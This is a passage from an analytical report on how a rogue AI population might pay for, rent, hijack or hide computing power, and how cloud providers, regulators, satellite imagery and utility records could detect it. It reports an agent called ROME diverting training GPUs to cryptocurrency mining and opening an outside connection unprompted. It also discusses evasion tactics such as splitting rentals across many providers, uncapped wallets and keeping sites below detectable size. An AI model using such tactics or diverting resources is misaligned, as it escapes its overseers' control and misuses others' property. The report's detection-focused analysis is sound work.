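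The revisions show that a payment can go unrecognized for a year or more, and that the ledger keeps the evidence until somebody can interpret it. A payment made in 2026 will still be on the ledger in 2036, whereas an internet provider may delete its record of a large file transfer within months. An AI that earned its money by selling legitimate services might never appear in these totals, since nothing would mark its wallets as criminal.

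### The IC3 survey on "unstoppable" agents

The survey by Allen and colleagues also discusses AIs that might fund themselves. The Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group that spans several universities, published it in June 2026 and revised it in August. Most of the survey concerns other links between AI and cryptocurrency, and only a few paragraphs cover what it calls Unstoppable Autonomous Agents. It defines these as autonomous agents that cannot be shut down and that may also control wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Somebody might deploy one deliberately, or an agent built to provide a service might escape its sandbox and replicate.

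The survey claims that the capabilities behind such agents are emerging and improving rapidly, and that the harms could be severe. It reports no experiments of its own on this. For the trend, it relies on METR's finding that the length of the tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of acceleration. For replication, it cites tests by Pan and colleagues and by Black and colleagues, noting in particular that the models in the latter tests struggled with identity checks. It also cites the theory of instrumental convergence, which predicts that agents with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and self-preservation.

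The survey's statement that replication onto external infrastructure "remains out of reach" is now too strong, because the Palisade agents replicated onto deliberately weak servers. They faced no identity check because they broke in. Such checks protect only the machines an AI tries to rent.

The survey uses "unstoppable" as part of a definition and names no existing agent that meets it. A wallet that nobody can freeze does not make the agent impossible to stop, but somebody would have to find every computer it runs on and get the owners to act.

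Allen and colleagues leave open which technical and institutional mechanisms could reliably detect such agents and shut them down where no single party has the authority to intervene. For agents in general, they suggest spending caps, limits on the rate of transactions, and circuit breakers that suspend an agent's permissions when its spending looks abnormal. These would help if the developer had built them into the agent's wallet, but an escaped agent could generate a new key with no spending cap.

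The survey is more useful on the law. US financial regulation applies mainly to the operators of services that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. If an AI holds its own keys and pays other agents directly, without a human directing its transactions, it is unclear whom the authorities could hold responsible.

### The seller who has to deliver

Some sellers have nothing to ship and need to know only that the payment arrived. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) gives the example of Venice.ai, which accepts cryptocurrency for the use of AI models and doesn't require an account.

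A seller of physical goods needs a delivery address. Chen allegedly laundered money through yachts, private jets and a Picasso bought through a New York auction house, according to Blockworks, and somebody had to receive each of those purchases. Computer hardware also has to be delivered. On the earlier assumptions, 10,000 running copies of a large model need 1,600 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost $48 million, about an eighth of what the Bitget thieves took. They would arrive as 200 servers, each weighing over 100 kilograms, at a building where somebody has to sign for them and plug them in.

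## Rented and stolen cloud computing

Renting cloud computing would remove most of the traces that a rogue AI population would leave by owning hardware, such as the shipment, the cooling plant and the electricity account. The cloud provider, a company that owns data centers and rents out the machines in them, has already bought the chips and arranged the power supply, and the tenant logs in remotely. The data center still exists, but a large number of chips there would not raise suspicion.

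Renting also costs less up front than buying. Renting 1,600 chips, enough to run 10,000 copies of a large model, would cost $96,000 a day at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour. At that rate, the total rent would reach the chips' $48 million purchase price after about 16 months.

The drawback of renting is that the cloud provider bills for the machines, monitors them around the clock and can shut them off. Rented computing is easy to hide from satellites and electricity companies, but much harder to hide from a provider that has a reason to look.

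### What a provider observes

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud providers know about their customers, using six interviews and the privacy policies of large and small providers. A provider usually has the customer's name, billing address, card details, login times and internet addresses, many of which a customer can fake. It also knows which chips the customer rented and for how many hours. Heim and colleagues consider these usage records nearly impossible to falsify, because the provider is measuring the use of its own machines.

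Providers also record power draw and network traffic to keep the service running, and some record how busy each chip is. A customer could disguise these patterns by changing how its software runs, though this would probably slow the software down.

Cloud providers do not normally inspect their customers' code or data. Their systems are designed to prevent it, because few businesses would put confidential data on a machine that the provider could read. So a provider may know that a customer kept 64 chips busy for a month and sent several terabytes to outside addresses, but not which model was running or what it was doing.

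Load patterns can partly reveal what kind of workload a customer is running. Heim and colleagues cite software that distinguished AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy, and other software that classified workloads from power draw alone. They caution that the researchers mostly generated the test workloads themselves, on a few types of hardware. An error rate of 5% may also be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

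Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished training from inference (running a finished model to get answers) would be of limited use against a rogue AI population. Many legitimate companies also rent chips for inference, often with the same open-weight models, so their load patterns would look the same. The rogue population's work would differ in its content, which the provider does not see.

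Heim and colleagues' proposals also target much larger customers. One reporting threshold they discuss, 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days. A population using 1,600 chips for inference would fall far below it.

A provider can easily close an account it suspects, but closing every account that runs a particular model is much harder. Heim and colleagues wrote that a provider might need to disable an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, but they judged that providers could not yet do this without looking at customers' code or data.

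### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers affiliated with Alibaba, gives an example of a cloud provider's monitoring detecting suspicious activity. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the servers used to train the agent model ROME. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining.

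The researchers first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed the agent starting the actions that caused the traffic. The agent had diverted GPUs, the chips used for AI training, to mining. In one instance it had also opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. None of this was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

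This is good evidence that an agent can divert computing power without being told to, but much weaker evidence that an AI can fund itself. The only account of the incident comes from the team that built the agent, and it does not give the number of GPUs, the duration, the amount mined or the owner of any wallet that received it. It also does not show that the agent was planning to escape or to keep the money. The team describes the behavior as a side effect of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

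The firewall reacted to network traffic, so it might have missed a hidden AI model. Mining software has to exchange data with outside servers, in patterns that security tools recognize. A diverted GPU running another copy of a model would not produce those patterns. The researchers could trace the traffic to the agent only because they had its logs. A provider dealing with an unknown tenant would have had only the alerts and would have had to guess at the cause.

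AI companies have the same advantage when they investigate agents on their own machines. According to METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026), which summarizes an assessment published in May, agents inside AI companies in early 2026 could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active company investigation. A rogue deployment is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) adds that the agents could plausibly have started a small one. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment voluntarily, and each could have withdrawn without public notice.

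The finding also depends on somebody actively investigating, and OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents were doing in July.

### Four sources of computing

A rogue AI population could rent computing power from a large cloud provider, a small reseller or a decentralized market, or it could use other people's accounts and machines without permission. Different people could notice the activity in each case.

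| Source | Who could notice | What they could see | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | The provider's fraud and security teams | Identity, payment, chip-hours, traffic, load | Very many similar customers |
| Small GPU reseller | The reseller, and any larger provider it rents from | The customer's details at one company, the load perhaps at another | Few security staff, and a strong wish to keep big customers |
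| Decentralized GPU market | The owner of each machine, and anyone who reads the payment ledger | One machine's load and traffic, or payments between addresses | Nobody sees the whole population |
| Hijacked account or machine | The real account holder or owner, and the provider | An unexpected bill, a slow machine, a change in usage | The identity on file is genuine |

Large clouds have the best detection tools, and they usually limit how many advanced chips a new account can rent until staff approve more. But 200 servers is a routine order for them. At eight chips per server, the same order would take up 80% of the stock of a reseller that owns 2,000 chips. The reseller's owner would probably know the customer by name, but would be reluctant to ask questions that might drive that customer away.

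If the reseller itself rents from a larger company, the larger company can measure the load but knows only the reseller. The reseller, which knows the customer, may not have those measurements.

A decentralized GPU market matches people who have spare chips with people who want to use them, often for payment in cryptocurrency. The owners may be small companies or individuals with a few gaming computers. They physically control their machines and could in principle examine them more closely than a large cloud provider would examine a customer's server, but most have little reason to, and many would not know what to look for. When payments go through a public ledger, investigators can trace them as described earlier, but the ledger does not show what the buyer ran.

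These markets suit small models best, because a small model fits on one high-end consumer card. A trillion-parameter model would have to be spread over dozens of such cards, often in different houses, and home internet connections would slow it down badly. So a population that depended on these markets would probably have to run weaker models or look for the few owners who rent out whole data-center servers.

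An AI that hijacks a cloud account doesn't pay for it, but the account's owner gets the bill. One server with eight chips costs about $14,400 a month at the assumed price, which a small business would notice quickly. A large company with a cloud budget in the millions might assume the charge came from one of its own projects. The provider may notice before the owner does, for example when a customer that has only ever hosted a website suddenly rents AI chips.

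A hijacked machine in a company's own server room produces no rental bill, so its owner would have to notice the load, the heat or the traffic. ROME effectively hijacked the machines it was training on, and was detected through the traffic. Hijacked machines would also be an unreliable place for an AI population to run, because the real owner can reinstall the software or switch the machine off at any time for unrelated reasons.

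### Agents that need almost no hardware

A rogue AI population might not need to rent AI chips. An agent consists of a language model, which decides what to do, and a fairly simple program, which gives the model information and carries out its decisions. The program can run on an ordinary laptop and send requests to a model hosted by another company through an API, an interface between programs. The company charges for each token.

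Ten thousand such agents would leave hardly any physical trace of their own. The model would still use the 2.7 MW estimated earlier, but in the host's data center. Heim and colleagues exclude this kind of service from their definition of a compute provider, so their account of what providers can see does not apply here.

An API host can see much more than a company that only rents out servers, because it processes every request and generates every answer. It can search the requests and answers for signs of misuse, and it can stop the agents by closing their accounts, since they would have no weights of their own to run elsewhere.

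The host might not notice a harmful plan. It handles too many requests for people to read, so it has to rely on automated filters, and most steps in such a plan look harmless by themselves. A request to summarize an email, for example, is suspicious only if the host knows how the agent got the email. Some hosts also promise business customers not to keep their requests, which makes it harder to reconstruct a pattern later.

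Developers of closed models can cut an API agent off from those models almost completely, because they and a few partners are the only suppliers. An agent that uses an open-weight model could switch to another host, such as Venice.ai, so a population of these agents is hardest to stop when many companies offer the model.

### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the EU appears to have a general rule requiring cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that US providers, and foreign resellers of their services, verify the identity of foreign customers to deter malicious cyber activity. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the proposal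 as unfinished in March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed.

A narrower rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that suppliers must obtain information about the data center's "know your customer" checks, including whether anyone in those countries owns or controls its customers. If the data center can't or won't provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use.

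The license requirement starts at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in US export rules. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, enough to run about 4,700 copies under the earlier assumptions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that sites networked to work as a single facility count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by dividing the chips among its buildings.

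The rule does little against a rogue AI population, which has no headquarters in China or anywhere else. A front company whose owner is in an unlisted country would not count toward the threshold, however many chips it rented. But the checks might help indirectly, because data center operators that must ask who controls their customers will keep better records.

The rule may also change. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, and the rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules and had supported a bill to expand its authority.

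Congress is considering further measures, also aimed at China. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that three chip bills were set to join the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. The revised version of one of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban China from remote access to the most advanced chips, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

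The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June, may be more relevant here. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that it would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by foreign adversaries. A rogue AI is not a foreign adversary in the usual sense, but a provider reporting a suspicious tenant would often not yet know which of the two it was.

In the EU, the AI Act mainly regulates those who develop, sell or use AI systems. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity does cover cloud providers, but it requires them to secure their systems and report serious incidents, not to verify their customers. EU law also requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, which helps authorities locate the data centers but not identify their customers. Providers in both jurisdictions still check for payment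 fraud and sanctioned customers, even without a general rule requiring them to verify who their customers are.

Mandatory identification would make renting harder for an AI, but it would not affect hijacked accounts, whose owners have already passed the checks.

### One large tenancy or many small ones

A tenant with 1,600 chips would pay about $35 million a year at the assumed price, and would probably have to deal with sales staff, sign a contract and pass a credit check. If the same chips were divided into 200 tenancies of one server each, each tenancy would cost $480 a day, about what a small start-up might spend. If the tenancies were also spread over 20 providers, each provider would have ten apparently unrelated customers among thousands of a similar size. Heim and colleagues compare this to structuring, in which bank customers split up a large payment to stay below the reporting limit.

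No single provider could discover the pattern from its own records. Heim and colleagues recommend standardizing reports and combining them across providers so that authorities could piece it together. That would work best if the tenancies shared something, such as a payment source or a contact address. Combining the reports would mean sharing data about many innocent customers, and the scheme covers only customers with very large workloads.

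Splitting its computing among many rentals also creates risks for the population. Two hundred rentals need 200 accounts, each with an identity and a means of payment that could fail a check. If each account had a 1% chance of being investigated in a given month, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would be investigated that month is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Losing one server in 200 would hardly matter, but the investigators would then have a sample of the software, a payment to trace and perhaps a list of the machines that server had contacted.

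The copies would have to stay in contact to work together, but this takes very little bandwidth. A copy that writes 30 tokens a second produces about 120 bytes a second. If all 10,000 copies sent everything they wrote to a shared store, the total would be about 10 megabits a second, roughly as much as two high-definition video streams. Organizing the copies would probably be harder. They would have to divide up the work, replace lost members and check that messages came from other copies and not from investigators. Investigators could also follow any regular contact from one tenancy to another.

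Training a new model is much harder to divide. In ordinary training, the chips repeatedly combine their updates to the weights. For a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, a full set of updates is 2,000 GB, which takes about 4.4 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second, and a training run involves many thousands of these exchanges. Researchers have developed methods that exchange updates less often or compress them, so training across scattered sites is possible, but it is slower and more complicated. A population that wanted to train a large successor quickly would need thousands of chips with fast connections in one place. Heim and colleagues also think providers could probably recognize large-scale training from data they already collect.

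## Finding a data center by its building, cooling plant and heat

A population that gathered thousands of chips in one place would need a building, a power supply and a way to get rid of the heat, all of which are at least partly visible from above. Researchers with no special access now use commercial satellite images to locate the biggest AI data centers and estimate their power use. Their work is the best public evidence on how large a site must be before it stands out, but nearly all of it covers sites whose owners were not trying to hide them, and some of those owners had announced the site to the press.

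### Where the search starts

According to the *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research institute that maps large AI data centers, its researchers usually learn about sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media rather than from satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county until they saw a large area of freshly cleared land. They then compared the buildings there with a known Amazon data center in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, they also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident in the same business park.

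Searching a whole country without a tip is much harder. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and frequent images, but each pixel covers 10 meters by 10 meters. Koopmanschap and Barten put the floor area of a 10 MW data center at roughly 2,000 square meters, or 20 pixels. That is enough to reveal a new building, but not its purpose.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst, recommends a resolution of at least 50 centimeters for recognizing a data center's equipment and lists image prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. A single set of images of the contiguous United States, which covers about 8 million square kilometers, would cost $120 million at the lowest price and $2.4 billion at $300 per square kilometer. A government hunting for a rogue AI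 could afford that, but people would have to examine the images because, according to the study, automated detection of data centers is still mostly conceptual.

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A year earlier, the figure was about 15%. The database concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the remaining capacity is not necessarily hidden. But the 46% figure doesn't measure how often Epoch AI would find a site that nobody had talked about. A rogue AI population would not announce its sites, so searchers would lose many of their usual starting points.

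### What to look for in the image

Epoch AI distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The cooling equipment usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building. The generators are also rectangular, but have no fans and stand in rows along the walls. High-voltage power from the grid enters the site at the substation, which in the United States usually looks like a gray slab with metal equipment and cables on top.

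Each of these signs has exceptions. The Federation of American Scientists notes that substations in hot, dry countries may be indoors, and that water-cooled chillers usually are. A nearby substation may also serve another customer, and the power plant can be far away. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis.

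The standard Amazon Web Services building is a more serious exception because it lacks obvious outdoor cooling fans, the most useful visual clue. Epoch AI says it can still hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips, so it could probably draw 10 MW or more. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips are packed more densely.

Images also can't show who controls the computers. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centers from others, and Epoch AI often can't tell which company uses a site, even after analyzing it in detail. Ownership records may not help either. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes developers working through opaque holding companies for as long as possible, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC. A front company for a rogue AI would therefore look fairly normal.

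### From fans to megawatts

Once analysts have found a data center, they can estimate its power use from its cooling plant. They first identify the type of equipment. Cooling towers, which usually evaporate water, have a few large fans, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones. The chillers at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, have 24 fans each. Counting the fans requires images with pixels of about 30 centimeters or less.

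Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model estimates how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the overhead factor for cooling and other losses. The earlier estimates set it at 1.3, while Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

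One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts, so the permit implies a capacity of 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the model's estimate. With an assumed cooling overhead of 1.1, the building's IT power would be about 191 MW and its facility power about 230 MW.

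Each of those fans handles about 15 MW, so a 10 MW data center could in principle manage with one, though it would probably have several smaller fans in case one failed. There is little to see at this size, which is where detection starts to become difficult.

Most estimates are less precise than the one for Omaha. Based on product specifications, the cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, and satellite images don't show how fast the fans are turning. The model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of reference values drawn from other evidence, but Epoch AI had also used those values to tune the model, so this is not an independent test. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

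An error of that size matters little when estimating how many AIs a site could run, because the number of copies each server can run is much less certain.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much bigger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

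Estimating computing capacity from power adds another uncertainty, because the result depends on the type of chip, which is usually not visible. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the whole site at 237 MW of IT power and about 199,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2 kW each. It projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW each. If that is right, a given amount of cooling equipment will correspond to nearly three times as much computing power by then.

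### Checking the image against the paperwork

Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so in the United States data centers normally need an air quality permit for them. The permit typically gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and their total capacity often matches the site's peak power. Generator capacity is becoming a less reliable guide, since some of the largest AI data centers have much less backup than they would need to run at full power. Epoch AI therefore compares as many sources as it can. For each building at Abilene, it had six estimates of facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

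Images can also show that a company's claims are wrong. The Federation of American Scientists study followed the developer Khazna's construction of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, the company announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows that it had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. The company had first promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

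The first signs of work at Ajman, two fenced yards and some temporary storage units, were visible in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project. But the analyst knew where to look and what the yards later became. At the time, nothing showed that they belonged to a data center rather than a warehouse or a shopping mall. The study lists eight stages of construction that satellites can follow, from clearing the site to commissioning, and the cooling equipment and substations don't appear until the seventh. So a searcher may have well over a year of images of a building site before being able to identify it as a data center.

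The study's other case is Colossus, xAI's first data center in Memphis. The local utility had published a satellite image marking one substation as 8 MW and another, still to be built, as 150 MW. The analyst saw a third substation about the size of the 150 MW one and inferred that it could supply about as much power. The utility's later statements broadly confirmed this and gave a planned total of 300 MW. Epoch AI's estimate from the cooling equipment was much less precise, at 200 to 500 MW. The substations gave the better estimate only because the utility had published the capacity of one of similar size.

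Colossus also had far more gas turbines than the 15 temporary ones for which xAI had been offered permits. Photographs from a specially commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. After complaints from the public, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Aircraft can photograph a building at a resolution of a few centimeters and from an angle that shows its sides as well as its roof. Unlike a state, a rogue AI population could not close the airspace above its data centers.

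Paperwork would be less useful in the search for a rogue AI, because a front company could skip the permits. However, a site with generators and no permits might attract an inspector sooner than one that had applied for them.

### Heat seen from orbit

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat, but the heat from a small site is hard to detect with thermal imaging from space.

The American Landsat 8 and 9 satellites provide free thermal images. The USGS, the US Geological Survey, gives the thermal sensors' pixel size as 100 meters. It resamples the images to 30 meters to match the other bands, which adds no detail. One pixel therefore covers 100 × 100 = 10,000 square meters. If all the heat from a data center came from within one pixel, the average would be:

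10 MW / 10,000 m² = 1,000 W/m²

0.1 MW / 10,000 m² = 10 W/m²

The first figure is about the intensity of direct sunlight at noon on a clear day, and the second is about 1% of that. If the site were centered on the point where four pixels meet, each pixel would get only a quarter of the heat.

But a thermal satellite mainly measures infrared radiation from roofs and the ground, and most of a data center's heat leaves as warm air or water vapor. Researchers at Arizona State University measured the warm air at four data centers near Phoenix. Air leaving the condensers was 14 to 25 °F (8 to 14 °C) warmer than the surrounding air, according to Construction Dive, and neighborhoods a third of a mile away warmed by 1.3 to 4 °F. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes the work as the first to measure air temperatures directly, upwind and downwind of data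 centers. The warm air is nearly transparent to a satellite, though a thermometer on the street can detect it.

Suppose 5% of the heat warms roofs and equipment and leaves as radiation. The signal then falls to 50 W/m² for the 10 MW site and 0.5 W/m² for the 0.1 MW site. At ordinary temperatures, a surface radiates about 6 W/m² more for each degree Celsius of warming, so the pixels would look about 8 °C and 0.08 °C warmer. The 5% is a guess. At 1%, the larger site would look less than 2 °C warmer. Roof temperatures routinely differ by several degrees with color and material, so a 10 MW site might appear as a warm spot, but a 0.1 MW site would look like an ordinary building.

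A widely reported working paper seems to contradict this. Andrea Marinoni of the University of Cambridge and colleagues used satellite data to study 8,472 data centers built outside urban areas, and estimated that they warmed the land around them by 2 °C on average. If waste heat were the cause, free satellite data would be very useful for finding even quite small sites. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, argues that the concrete roofs and car parks explain the warming, since most of these sites draw only about 10 to 20 MW. Fortune (2026) reports a similar objection from independent researchers. Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which sells services to data center operators, but a rough calculation supports his argument. The pixels in the working paper are 500 meters wide, so 10 MW comes to 40 W/m² before subtracting the heat carried away by the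 air. The blogger Masley calculates that exhaust heat could account for at most 3% of the observed warming, so the satellites mostly detected the effect of constructing a building.

Commercial thermal images are much sharper than Landsat's. The British company SatVu, which launched its second satellite, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026, sells images with a resolution of 3.5 meters. About 816 pixels of that size fit into one Landsat pixel, and a building of 2,000 square meters would fill about 163 of them. Images this sharp can show individual chillers and transformers instead of an average over the whole site and its car park.

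SatVu (2025) published an image of a site in Rockdale, Texas, and says it shows which parts of the facility were active and which were dormant. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company can tell from orbit when a data center starts operating. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, published without error rates. They are plausible for large sites that the customer already knows about, because a chiller removing megawatts of heat should be warmer than one that is switched off. But the Rockdale site is a bitcoin mine, one of the standard lookalikes for an AI data center, so the image doesn't show that heat can distinguish the two.

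At 3.5 meters, even the outdoor condenser of a 100 kW site might show up as a warm pixel or two, but so would the air conditioner on a dentist's office. A searcher could try to tell them apart by looking at the same roof at different times. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures throughout the day, because its chips run constantly. An office cools down at night, though a cold store or a supermarket full of refrigerators does not. Landsat is poorly suited to this test because its two satellites normally pass at the same time of morning, and together they pass only every eight days, according to *Surface Temperature Satellite Data*, a guide from Indonesia's mapping agency, Badan Informasi Geospasial. SatVu can take images at night, and DataCentreNews UK reports that the company expects a future constellation to make up to 20 visits a day.

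### How small a site can be

The smaller the data center, the more its cooling equipment resembles what other buildings have. Koopmanschap and Barten examined this for several sizes, using manufacturers' designs and US statistics on commercial buildings. The table gives their results for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say less about the cooling equipment at 100,000 H100-equivalents, so the entry for that size is based on the features Epoch AI looks for.

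| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Lookalikes | Detectability from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small condensers outside a 12-meter container | Any building with a packaged air conditioner | Infeasible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices | Much harder |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling-tower arrays or large water-cooled chiller plants | Much larger commercial buildings, some factories, cryptocurrency mines | Mostly detectable |
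| 100,000 | 100 MW | Long rows of chillers or cooling towers, with a substation | Heavy industry, the largest cryptocurrency mines | Detectable, and difficult to conceal |

A data center's cooling plant starts to stand out between 1 and 10 MW. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, so a smaller data center uses the same chillers as a hotel. A 10 MW site is conspicuous because its cooling plant is larger than a building of its size normally needs. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 0.1 MW, a data center's cooling equipment looks like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of US commercial buildings.

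Part of the evidence for the 10 MW limit is a test of software that classifies buildings in satellite images, published by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the software recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

This is thin evidence for a precise limit. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the software might start to work at 4 MW or at 9 MW. The four misses also don't prove that small sites can't be detected, since a classifier that finds half of them would miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites the software was tested on. If there were 30, it could have found them all and still miss as many as 10% of such sites in general. They acknowledge that their limit depends on a single open study, and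 that more effort or a government's secret capabilities might reveal smaller facilities.

The Federation of American Scientists study, which concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, is more pessimistic and warns that even these may be too generic to find without knowing the location in advance. Both assessments can be right if recognizing a data center in a picture is much easier than searching a country for one. Clymer's result shows that software can recognize a data center in a picture. To search a country, the software would also have to reject nearly all the other buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate for it.

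### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Suppose that the test in the earlier example, which wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, also catches every rogue data center, and that its flags lead to inspections.

If investigators had a list of the world's data centers above 0.1 MW, up to 30,000 of them, and a rogue AI controlled one, a test that flagged that one and 1% of the others would leave about 300 sites to inspect. Ten teams that each inspected one site a day would finish in about six weeks. The test would need something like ownership or customer records as well as any images, because the rogue data center would look like the rest.

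If the site is not on any list, investigators have to search ordinary buildings. The United States alone has several million commercial buildings. Among 5 million buildings, the test would raise about 50,000 false alarms, and the same ten teams would need 20 years to inspect them all. To keep false alarms to 300, the test could wrongly flag only about one building in 17,000.

Visible cooling equipment falls far short of that standard. Even the best clue, a cooling tower that seems too large for its building, would match about 150,000 buildings if 3% of the 5 million have one. Many of those towers are small rooftop units that an analyst could rule out by size, so the clue is still useful for finding 10 MW sites. For a 0.1 MW site, the clue would be a packaged air conditioner, which would match more than 2 million buildings.

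A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Applying another test with a 1% false-alarm rate to the 50,000 flagged buildings would leave 500 if the two tests' errors were unrelated. The errors will often be related, because a building such as a cold store has large chillers and gives off heat all night, so it could fail both tests for the same reason. If the second test wrongly flagged 20% of the 50,000, 10,000 buildings would remain. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining images with electricity records because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly suggests following up satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites.

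Inspectors' odds improve if there are many hidden sites. If the 1,600 containers estimated earlier for a million copies were all in the United States and the test caught only half, inspectors would have about 800 real sites among 50,800 flagged ones, or one in 64. Ten teams visiting flagged sites at random would probably find their first container within about a week, but finding all of them would take years. However, no published test can detect half of such containers while wrongly flagging only 1% of other buildings.

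## Finding it through electricity, chips and shipments

A data center that looks ordinary from above still needs electricity, and its chips came from one of a handful of manufacturers. Utilities, chip companies, shippers and customs offices keep records of the power and chips they handle, mainly to send bills and collect duties. These records therefore show that somebody bought something more reliably than they show what it is for.

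### What a utility sees

A data center that runs around the clock has a high load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. An office that peaks at 100 kW in the afternoon might average 45 kW over the week, a load factor of 0.45. A data center with the same peak might average 90 kW. A utility with hourly meter readings can calculate the load factor of every customer without visiting any of them.

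A utility usually knows about a 10 MW customer before the site opens, because the customer has to apply for the connection and the utility may have to build a new line. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the size of the load doesn't show that a site is running AI, because smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospital campuses also draw many megawatts continuously. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and think this is probably too little for power use to reveal a secret data center. At either size, the utility knows about the customer but may have no reason to doubt what the customer says the power is for.

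A 1 MW site has an electrical load similar to that of a large hotel, a hospital or a cold store. A 100 kW site uses 876,000 kilowatt-hours a year, less than many large supermarkets, and millions of other sites draw a similar amount of power.

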